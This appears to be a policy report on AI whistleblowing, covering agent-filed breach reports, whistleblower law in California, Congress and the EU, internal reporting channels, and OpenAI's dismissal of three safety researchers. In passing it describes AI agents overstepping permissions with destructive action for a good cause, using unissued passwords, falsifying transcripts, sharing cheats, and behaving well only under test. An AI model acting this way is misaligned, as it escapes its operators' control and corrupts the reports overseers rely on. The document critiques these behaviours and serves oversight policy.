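It is also dangerous to teach models that a good cause justifies going beyond their permissions. OpenAI found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack took destructive action to stop other agents from transferring private data. Their aim was better than that of the agents they opposed, but an operator can't safely run a system that destroys things whenever it judges the cause good enough, since an agent misled by a planted file would act with the same confidence.

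An AI system can be a useful inside witness without choosing who receives its reports. People can decide that in advance, and can include someone outside the developer. For example, the agent's reporting tool could automatically send a copy to an independent body that has agreed to protect confidential material. A manager could not then suppress the report, and the agent would not have to break any rule to send it. This would keep most of the benefits of an AI whistleblower while avoiding the worst risks of letting a model email the press.

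### When a report counts as a lead

An AI system's report deserves follow-up when it describes a specific event that someone can check, such as a login to a named server at a given time, and when the system had access to what it claims to have seen. The overseer should know what the model's training rewarded, and should receive the report in its original wording, with the evidence attached, from a store that neither the agents nor the managers can edit. A report that doesn't meet some of these conditions may still be true, but it will be harder to check.

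A credible lead from an AI system is enough reason to preserve the records and, if the possible harm is severe, to pause the activity, but punishing a person or a company requires confirmation. That confirmation has to come from evidence that the reporting system and its copies could not have written or altered, and a person should read that evidence directly.

| What the AI system reports | What could confirm it |
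|---|---|
| It used a password that nobody had issued to it | Login records from the server it entered, kept where the agent can't change them |
| Another agent falsified its transcript | A separate live record of the commands that actually ran |
| Other agents are sharing ways to cheat | The original messages, traced to the actions that produced them |
| An employee manipulated data | The source data and its edit history, followed by an interview with the employee |
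| It broke no rules | Independent tests and records, since a model that missed its own breach would report the same thing |

The last row matters most to an overseer who receives thousands of confessions that report no breach. The overseer can treat these as an all-clear only if someone has measured how often the model fails to report a breach. Staff could measure this by setting up harmless breaches and counting how many the model reports. But a model that recognises the test may report more faithfully than it would in real work, so the overseer should also compare its confessions with faults found later through other sources.

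## Writing the law that protects whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can confirm an AI agent's report, or who notices a fault that no agent reported. An employee who passes this information on can lose a job, a work visa and a large holding of shares. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate for a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the law's conditions. If a report misses one condition, the employer may be free to fire whoever made it.

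*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding that whistleblowers exposed 40 percent of fraud in other industries, against 16.5 percent for internal audits. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Both figures mostly concern conduct that was already illegal, and the SEC pays rewards, which none of the AI measures below would do. The figures show that insiders can be a major source of information, but not how many AI employees a new law would persuade to speak.

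### Four sets of rules

- **Section 1102.5** of California's Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower law. It matters most today because most leading American developers have their headquarters there.
- **SB 53** added section 1107.1 to the same code, for staff of companies that train frontier models.
- **The AI Whistleblower Protection Act** (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) would be the first federal law written for this industry.
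- **Article 87** of the EU AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act, from 2 August 2026. The European AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, before that protection began.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In late September 2026, its sponsor Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, as Senator Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. For the House version, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no step after its referral to a committee on the day it was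 introduced.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Senate that will have a new Democratic majority, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

### One dangerous release, three witnesses

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose new model beats its competitors. During a routine safety test, staff discover that with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The testers believe these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, then releases the model. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law to use after a disaster, but nobody can say with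 confidence that the release is illegal.

Suppose three people know about the test and want to warn the government. One is a safety researcher who ran it. Another works for an outside organisation that evaluated the model under an agreement with the developer. The third is an engineer on a product team who read the results on an internal page. Each person's protection depends on how the law's drafters answered seven questions.

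### Whom the law protects

Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry, whatever their job, but not contractors. AI developers often use contractors to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses, so the law leaves out people who are likely to find faults.

SB 53 narrows the group further for reports of danger. It protects only a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the code defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The safety researcher qualifies, but the engineer may not. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a court could read the phrase broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could count, because the definition of an incident that LawAI quotes for this clause includes theft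 of a model's weights that leads only to loss of property. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risk. Employees have to guess which reading a court will choose before deciding whether to report a danger.

The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. SB 53's clause does not mention former staff, although people who have just left often have the most to report and face the least risk in reporting it.

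The outside evaluator is the hardest case. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work, so a freelancer whom the developer pays would qualify. The evaluator in the example works for the testing organisation, so she would have a claim against it but probably none against the developer. Yet the developer can punish her by cutting off her access, or by telling her employer that it will sign the next agreement only if she is not involved.

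Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose protecting anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the protection to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees. Senator Grassley was among those who objected to the dismissals, so the similar gap in his own AI whistleblower bill is surprising.

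The EU Directive has the broadest coverage. It protects the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former workers and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, and organisations connected with the person who made it. It would probably cover the evaluator.

### A breach of law, or a danger that is still legal

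Section 1102.5 protects a report of a "violation or noncompliance", so it applies only if the developer may have broken an existing rule. Often no such rule covers a new technology. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, slightly different services had replaced it, and the courts did not rule against those until 2005.

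SB 53 fills part of the gap. It lets covered employees report that a developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. As in the state's incident reporting rules, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. LawAI observes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would one that killed hundreds in separate incidents over several months. The danger must also arise in one of the ways the law lists. A cyberattack, for example, counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but not if a person directs it.

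The safety researcher could therefore have the right job and still lack protection. She expects tens of millions of dollars in damage, well short of a billion, so she would have to argue that a failure of critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and that the model would be acting largely on its own.

Other statutes have a lower threshold. Illinois protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes, and New York's law covers reports of serious harm to even one person.

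The federal bill uses similar words, but its definition of an "AI violation" covers a danger only if there is a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. The danger must be "substantial and specific" and threaten public safety, public health or national security. The definition also includes any breach of federal law connected with AI. The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, even if no one has.

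Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any response as a defence. In the example, it would cite its weak safeguards. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects reports of what the person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. The researcher would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the safeguards were inadequate, not that they were. Deleting the phrase would still spare her from arguing over a term no court has interpreted.

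The EU Directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that complies with the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. It has no general category for dangers that break no law. Such a category is less necessary in the EU than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a model is on sale in Europe, releasing it with safeguards that staff consider useless may itself be a breach.

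### Who may receive the report

All four sets of rules protect both reports to a government authority and reports made within the company. Protecting reports to the government matters because an employee who may only report internally depends on the managers whose decisions are in question.

Section 1102.5, SB 53 and the federal bill list different authorities to whom a whistleblower may report. Section 1102.5 allows a report to any government or law enforcement agency. For a danger that breaks no law, the only authorities SB 53 lists are the Attorney General and "a federal authority". It does not define that term, which may not include members of Congress. The researcher could not report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. The federal bill lists regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and any member or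 committee of Congress.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who filed a report, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. LawAI warns that the law does not forbid companies from trying to find out who filed a report. A company might identify the person quickly if only a few dozen covered employees may use the channel.

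None of the American measures protects someone who goes to a newspaper. The EU Directive does in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. It gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to provide feedback, so the employee knows when a lack of response counts as a failure.

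Advocates of stronger American whistleblower law have not settled whether it should protect public disclosure. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting it because doing so has no precedent in the United States. In the same month, they joined Gitau and Sayidali in recommending that the federal bill protect it, on conditions much like Europe's. Conditional protection seems better, because without it a developer that can count on a slow regulator has little to fear from a report.

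### How sure the employee must be

All four sets of rules protect employees who make a reasonable mistake, because employees would rarely speak up if they had to be right, since outsiders hold much of the proof. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 require "reasonable cause to believe", the federal bill uses "reasonably believes" and the EU Directive requires "reasonable grounds to believe". According to Ganz and Koch, the test is whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same thing in the same circumstances.

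Illinois requires only good faith, so an honest but unreasonable belief would be enough. SB 53 also uses the good-faith standard, but only to decide who may use the internal channel. A researcher who files an honest report there on thin evidence has used the channel properly. But if her name leaks and the company punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53's retaliation clause, which requires reasonable cause. The simplest fix would be to protect employees from retaliation when they report internally in good faith, since internal reports reveal nothing to outsiders.

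Safety researchers' job is to find danger, and some American courts give less protection to "duty speech", meaning reports people make as part of their normal work. Section 1102.5 expressly protects such reports. SB 53's danger clause has no such wording, even though it covers only employees whose work is to deal with risk. Ganz and Koch recommend that laws protect duty speech explicitly.

### Who has to prove what

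A company that fires a whistleblower will usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues discuss one of OpenAI's 2026 dismissals and point out that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. The company holds the emails, the performance reviews and the minutes of the meeting where managers made the decision.

SB 53 and the federal bill deal with this in two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. It need not be the only factor or the main one, and the employee only has to show that this is more likely than not.
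2. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This is a much higher standard.

Suppose the researcher reports in March, and the company fires her in May for sending a file to her personal email account. She can show that her manager discussed the report when he recommended dismissal. Besides proving that she sent the file, the company would then need strong evidence that it fires people for this, such as records of colleagues who did the same and lost their jobs.

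The first step can still be hard, since the manager may not have written anything down. California's SB 497, a 2023 law, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5. SB 53's own clause contains no such presumption, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one to the federal bill. The EU Directive goes further and sets no time limit. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other grounds.

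### What a wronged employee can recover

California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. Neither sum would deter a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit is the more serious threat, but commentators disagree about what a whistleblower can win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, while LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. The text FindLaw reproduces mentions only lawyers' fees and court orders, but adds that these remedies come on top of those in other laws, a provision courts will have to interpret.

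The court orders may matter more than money. An employee can ask a judge to block or reverse a dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal.

The federal bill offers reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and can take the case to a jury if the department has not decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add court orders like those available in California. The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which already lets the department order reinstatement before a final ruling, so this difference from California's law may be smaller than it looks.

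Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, so the value of double back pay depends on whether equity counts. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 percent in equity. If half is equity and an engineer is out of work for a year, doubling only the cash half yields about $557,000, which just replaces what she lost. If equity counts, the award is about $1.1 million. American courts have not settled whether it does, and one recently held that stock options are not "wages". The bill could remove the doubt by adding a few words to its definition of back pay.

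An employee on an H-1B visa (for skilled foreign workers) needs an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country, and a payment two years later does not help someone who has already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose giving such employees temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. They also propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison sentences for managers who deliberately retaliate. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $200 million, so Congress would need to reserve fines of that size for serious cases.

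### Contracts that forbid speaking

A confidentiality agreement can deter an employee from using any other legal protection if the employee believes it is binding. The exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI would have barred even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI withdrew the agreement, but the law that allowed it to propose such terms did not change.

An early version of SB 53 prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing. LawAI warned that this wording might not cover an agreement with one individual. The enacted clause adds the word "contract" and forbids contracts that prevent reports under section 1102.5. The federal bill instead provides that its rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract", including an agreement to settle disputes through private arbitration.

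SB 53 is stronger on this point because it forbids the company to enter into the contract at all. Under the federal bill, a developer could still give employees a frightening agreement that no court would enforce, and many would obey it. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying an SEC rule that makes it unlawful to impede a report to the Commission, even if no employee stayed silent as a result.

None of the American measures would have let Kokotajlo speak as he wished. They cancel a contract only where it blocks a protected disclosure, and criticising a company in public isn't one. With these laws in force, he could have signed OpenAI's agreement and still reported a qualifying danger to the government, but the laws would not have protected him for giving an interview.

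### How the three witnesses fare

The table applies each law to the cyberattack case, assuming that the developer has made no false public statement.

| | Safety researcher | Outside evaluator | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of law | No claim against the developer | Same as the researcher |
| SB 53 | Right job, but the expected harm is probably too small | Not covered | Probably not covered |
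| Federal bill, if passed | Probably protected; the developer would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response | Protected if the developer pays her directly, otherwise only against her own employer | Same as the researcher |
| EU Directive | Probably protected if the release may breach the AI Act | Probably protected | Same as the researcher |

The EU row is written for a witness who works in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but if her employer fired her for it, she would probably need an American law to protect her.

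Small changes in the facts can change who is protected. If the model gave expert help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands, SB 53 would clearly protect the researcher, but still not the evaluator and probably not the engineer. In Bullock and Arnold's original version, written before SB 53 passed, the company also misrepresents its test results. SB 53 now forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee could report such a lie under section 1102.5. But if the danger is too small to count as catastrophic, the ban may not cover the lie either.

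### Did the amendments leave SB 53 covering too few people?

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The early version that LawAI reviewed covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, a scope LawAI called "close to ideal". The bill no longer covered the first three groups when Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. Other changes strengthened the law by lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries from 100 people to 50 and extending the ban on silencing staff to contracts.

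Supporters of the narrower scope have a reasonable case. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. The narrower scope also means that fewer people can take confidential information outside the company. The California Legislature's analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", and Newsom, who had vetoed the broader SB 1047, might also have vetoed a wider bill.

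"Illusion" is too strong a word for SB 53 as a whole, mainly because the law protects far more people than its whistleblower clause suggests. It turned several safety promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers must report critical incidents. Any employee, on any team, who reasonably believes that a company has broken one of these duties can report it under section 1102.5.

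It fits contractors and outside evaluators better, since they gained nothing. The argument about expertise is also weaker than it looks, because an agency can give more weight to a specialist's report without letting the company fire other employees for reporting. Protecting only the safety team also makes reporting depend on one small group, often under a single manager. If that manager discourages reports, an engineer on another team may be the only other source, and SB 53 gives her the least reason to speak about a danger that is still legal.

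### Trade secrets, national security and mistaken reports

Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets. LawAI notes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. The American measures avoid this problem by protecting only reports to the government or within the company. A competitor learns nothing from a confidential report to the Attorney General unless the government leaks it.

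The remaining problem is that an employee might be sued for telling the government. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so a developer could argue that a report containing trade secrets was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could settle the question by extending the immunity to every disclosure that the bill protects, as Ganz and Koch recommend in general terms. The EU Directive already treats the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful when a report meets its conditions.

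National security is a reason to limit what whistleblowers disclose, but also one of the main reasons to protect them. A report on how a model helps to build a weapon could help someone build one, and every extra copy could leak. Yet insiders may be the first to notice that a foreign government could steal the model's weights. LawAI suggests a designated government office that can handle sensitive material, and Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from any right to go public. An employee can often describe the danger without giving the hazardous technical details, for example by naming the test, the result and the person who decided to ignore it. But if the designated office were the only protected route, one inattentive official could block a report, so the employee should also be able to go to a legislator with the necessary clearance.

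Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may misread a test, or not know that another team has already fixed the fault. If a mistaken report is confidential, the agency spends some hours on it and the company has to give some explanation, but the report doesn't by itself stop a release. The reasonable-belief standard already denies protection to reckless accusations.

Employers may worry that someone who expects to be fired will file a report to gain protection, and a 90-day presumption of retaliation would make this more tempting. But an employer that documented poor performance before the report should be able to rebut the presumption. Managers who keep no records until an employee complains have the most to lose from the rule.

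## Running a channel that staff will use

Whistleblower law mostly helps an employee after the company has punished her. Whether she reports a fault depends on what she expects to happen to the report and to herself in the weeks afterwards. Suppose that in the borrowed-password case the researcher's manager holds back her two pages because a product is due out in nine days. A working channel gives her another way to send them.

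### One report, from intake to reply

The first person to receive a researcher's report should not answer to her manager or to anyone who gains from the AI system's release. An outside firm can do this job, or an ombudsperson who reports to the board. The researcher files from her own computer, since the company can log what she does on its machines. The reporting site gives her a case number and a password so that she can answer the case handler's questions without giving her name, because one missing detail can otherwise end an anonymous case.

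The handler first has the server logs and the transcript locked so that nobody can alter them, then decides how urgent the case is. The EU Whistleblower Directive gives companies, as well as authorities, seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. Those deadlines suit an inquiry into false invoices but are too slow for this case, because the company could acknowledge the report on the seventh day, release the product on the ninth and still have almost three months left to reply. A channel for AI faults therefore needs a faster track, in which the handler decides within a day whether a running agent or a coming release makes the report urgent and, if so, sends it to a named director that same day.

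That director should not be an executive. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI about its reporting channels and "to whom those channels report". This matters most when a complaint concerns the people at the top. After OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, an investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal. But employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

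Staff also need to know that they can safely use the route to the board. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, reportedly for leaking information, says the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security. His own account is the only source for the warning, but a written rule that any employee may write to any director would have made such a warning impossible to justify.

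The reply should tell the researcher what the company found and what it changed. If she thinks the answer is wrong, she needs somewhere outside the company to take her report. The handler should give her the regulator's address when first acknowledging the report, because having to ask for it would reveal that she is thinking of going there.

### Anonymity in a team of five

Even an unsigned report can identify its writer. If only five people opened the overnight transcript and one of them argued with the manager about it, the manager will soon guess who wrote the report. The researcher could wait until the transcript goes into a weekly review that 60 people read, but most of the nine days will have passed by then.

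The handler can protect her more quickly by asking six teams for last month's login records as a routine check and finding the borrowed password among them. The case then rests on the server's records, and the manager has no reason to suspect that anyone filed a report. This works only if the handler makes such checks regularly, because a first check on the morning after an argument would make the manager suspect her.

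Ayres and Unkovic proposed another method in *Information Escrows* (2012). An employee leaves a sealed report with an intermediary, who opens it only when a second person makes a matching complaint, so neither has to go first. This suits complaints about a manager who repeatedly pressures testers to soften results, but it is poorly suited to urgent reports, such as one about an agent that currently has working passwords, because the report could stay sealed while the agent can still use them.

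In very small teams, the company can't honestly promise anonymity. It can promise to keep the name of the person reporting confidential, and it can forbid anyone to try to identify them. The ban has to cover the company's security staff, who can usually see who opened which document and when.

### What developers have published

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

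In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying it out. Reports about that officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, as OpenAI's old exit agreement did. The weak point is that the officer receives all other reports, because most breaches of a safety policy reflect on the person in charge of it, even when the report names somebody else. Google and Meta have general ethics hotlines for all their staff, where a warning about a model may arrive among complaints about expenses and harassment.

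A policy describes what should happen to a report. To judge whether it does happen, an outsider would need yearly figures on:

- how many reports concerned the safety of models, and how many of those were anonymous
- how long the company took to acknowledge and to close them
- how many it confirmed, and what it changed as a result
- how many of the people who filed later complained of retaliation or left

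A developer with only four safety reports in a year could publish ranges to avoid identifying anyone, and give the regulator the exact numbers.

### What happens to people who report fraud

The best evidence on reporting by insiders comes from research on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC about 7 percent.

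Tips played a larger part in a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its 2024 edition collected 1,921 cases from members who had investigated them. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent for internal audit, and about half of the tips came from employees. This survey covers smaller frauds, such as a clerk paying invoices to himself, and includes tips that were reported only within the company.

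Both samples contain only frauds that somebody found, so neither can show how many employees knew something and said nothing. A fraud also has at least one person behind it, whose colleagues may notice, whereas there may be no employee who knows that a model behaves well only during tests. The figures are most relevant to faults that staff have already seen, such as a bad test result or an ignored alert.

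Employees who report misconduct often suffer for it. In 82 percent of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person said they had lost the job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These employees were publicly named in major scandals, so the figure probably overstates the risk of a quiet internal report. But in surveys of ordinary staff by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, 79 percent of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. These figures include anything the respondents considered retaliation, such as being left out of decisions.

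AI researchers may be better protected than most employees because rival companies compete to hire them. But they may also have more to lose. Much of their pay is in equity, and the few companies that do frontier research might all hesitate to hire someone known for speaking out.

Money can offset some of this risk. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. Health care companies bill the government constantly, and employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Industries differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that money caused the difference. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that larger expected rewards under the same act led to more lawsuits and a higher share of settlements, which suggests that the additional cases were not mostly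 worthless.

Whistleblower awards would be hard to extend to AI because there is usually no stolen money to recover from a dangerous model, so the awards would have to come from penalties. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, and only when the penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a breach of California's SB 53 would yield at most $300,000, less than the reported median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer. An award scheme for AI would therefore need larger penalties or a separate fund, as well as a rule against paying employees who let a problem get worse before reporting it.

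### An invitation from New York

Authorities can open an outside reporting channel without a new law. In September 2026, New York's attorney general publicly asked AI workers to come forward with what they know, and the office has an online portal for whistleblowers. In 2022 it made a similar appeal to cryptocurrency workers and let them file anonymously. Unlike an internal hotline, a prosecutor can demand documents from a company.

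An engineer in San Francisco should check whether the law protects her before she uses the portal. California's general whistleblower law would cover her if she suspects a violation of the law. If the danger is legal, she would depend on SB 53, and a court might well read "the Attorney General" in that law as meaning only California's. An appeal to workers in other states would be more useful if it told them this.

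### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed.

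Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and all three wanted models to keep a chain of thought that people can read. Over the summer, Balesni helped write a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models with hidden reasoning. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar proposal and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Wang had signed a public call to slow down AI development.

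In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three and some of their colleagues into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The officers saw that some of them had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

The table lists the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them, along with the researchers' replies. It draws on their posts, their interviews and the letter they sent to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni made the letter public on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

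| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, removed sensitive details first and never shared company secrets |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
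| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said nobody told him what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. He said he believed OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes a post in which Balesni called the reasons "pretextual". Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

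OpenAI rejects this account. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, in which OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR, which produced the KJZZ report, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the firings. It also said that Wang's access to the mailbox was not itself the problem.

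### What outsiders can't check

Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the call to slow down, so if the company had wanted only to silence critics, it could have fired many others. The three fired researchers had all criticised the industry or OpenAI openly while they worked there. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Korbak had even posted that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did.

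On the other hand, the three were unusually important to the work that brought outsiders in, and firing them would be enough to frighten the rest. OpenAI has also given no public details about the main charge. It may have decent reasons, including the privacy of the people it fired and the secrecy of the model designs. But without those details, readers can't tell whether a serious breach happened.

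To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policies as they stood over the summer, the permission that Balesni says he received, and the files or messages that OpenAI considers mishandled. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal or talked to Greenblatt. Some of the evidence may no longer exist, and nobody can use deleted messages to prove or disprove that a researcher leaked a secret. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but they were a poor choice for conversations that he might later have to defend.

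The three deny leaking to The Information, and so does Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired. Even if that is true, they could have broken a rule in another way.

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. Even if the three people OpenAI dismissed were not whistleblowers and the dismissals were lawful, OpenAI could still have damaged its own correction channel. The three may also have raised protected concerns internally, but they would then have to show that those concerns contributed to their dismissals.

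### Rules that would have settled it

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. In its statement, OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say in their letter that the company was developing its policy for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". A dated, written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have settled much of this disagreement.

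Anthropic has since adopted such a rule. Under its agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", employees should share information with METR unless it falls into certain categories, such as model architectures. A rule like this would have protected Korbak when he discussed the agents' behaviour or METR's access to transcripts. It would not have protected anyone who passed on details of a new architecture, which is what OpenAI suspected had happened. The dispute would then have been about whether a given message contained such details.

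OpenAI and METR could also have agreed on one messaging system for the investigation, with each keeping a full copy. An investigator could then have read the conversations without asking for anybody's personal phone. Searching a phone for a leak can expose messages the owner sent to a lawyer, a regulator or a colleague with a complaint, so it frightens people who have nothing to do with the leak. Complaints about OpenAI itself should go to a confidential channel that the leak investigators can't open, not into the shared record.

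Under the last rule, the company would give written reasons before firing anyone who had worked with an outside evaluator or raised a safety concern in the past year. The reasons would name the policy, the date and the document involved. The employee could respond, and a reviewer from outside the company would examine the evidence in confidence. The reviewer would publish one of a few agreed findings: that the employee broke an existing rule, that others did the same without punishment, or that the evidence does not support the charge. Under this rule, OpenAI would not have had to reveal any secrets. If it feared a continuing leak, it could have suspended the employee's access during the review while still paying them in full.

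Each of the three cases would have become a fairly ordinary question of fact. In Wang's case, the reviewer would have looked for the mailbox's log and her request to remove the access. In Balesni's, the reviewer would have looked for the permission and the text he sent. In Korbak's, the reviewer would have checked whether anyone had told him before September not to use Signal with METR.

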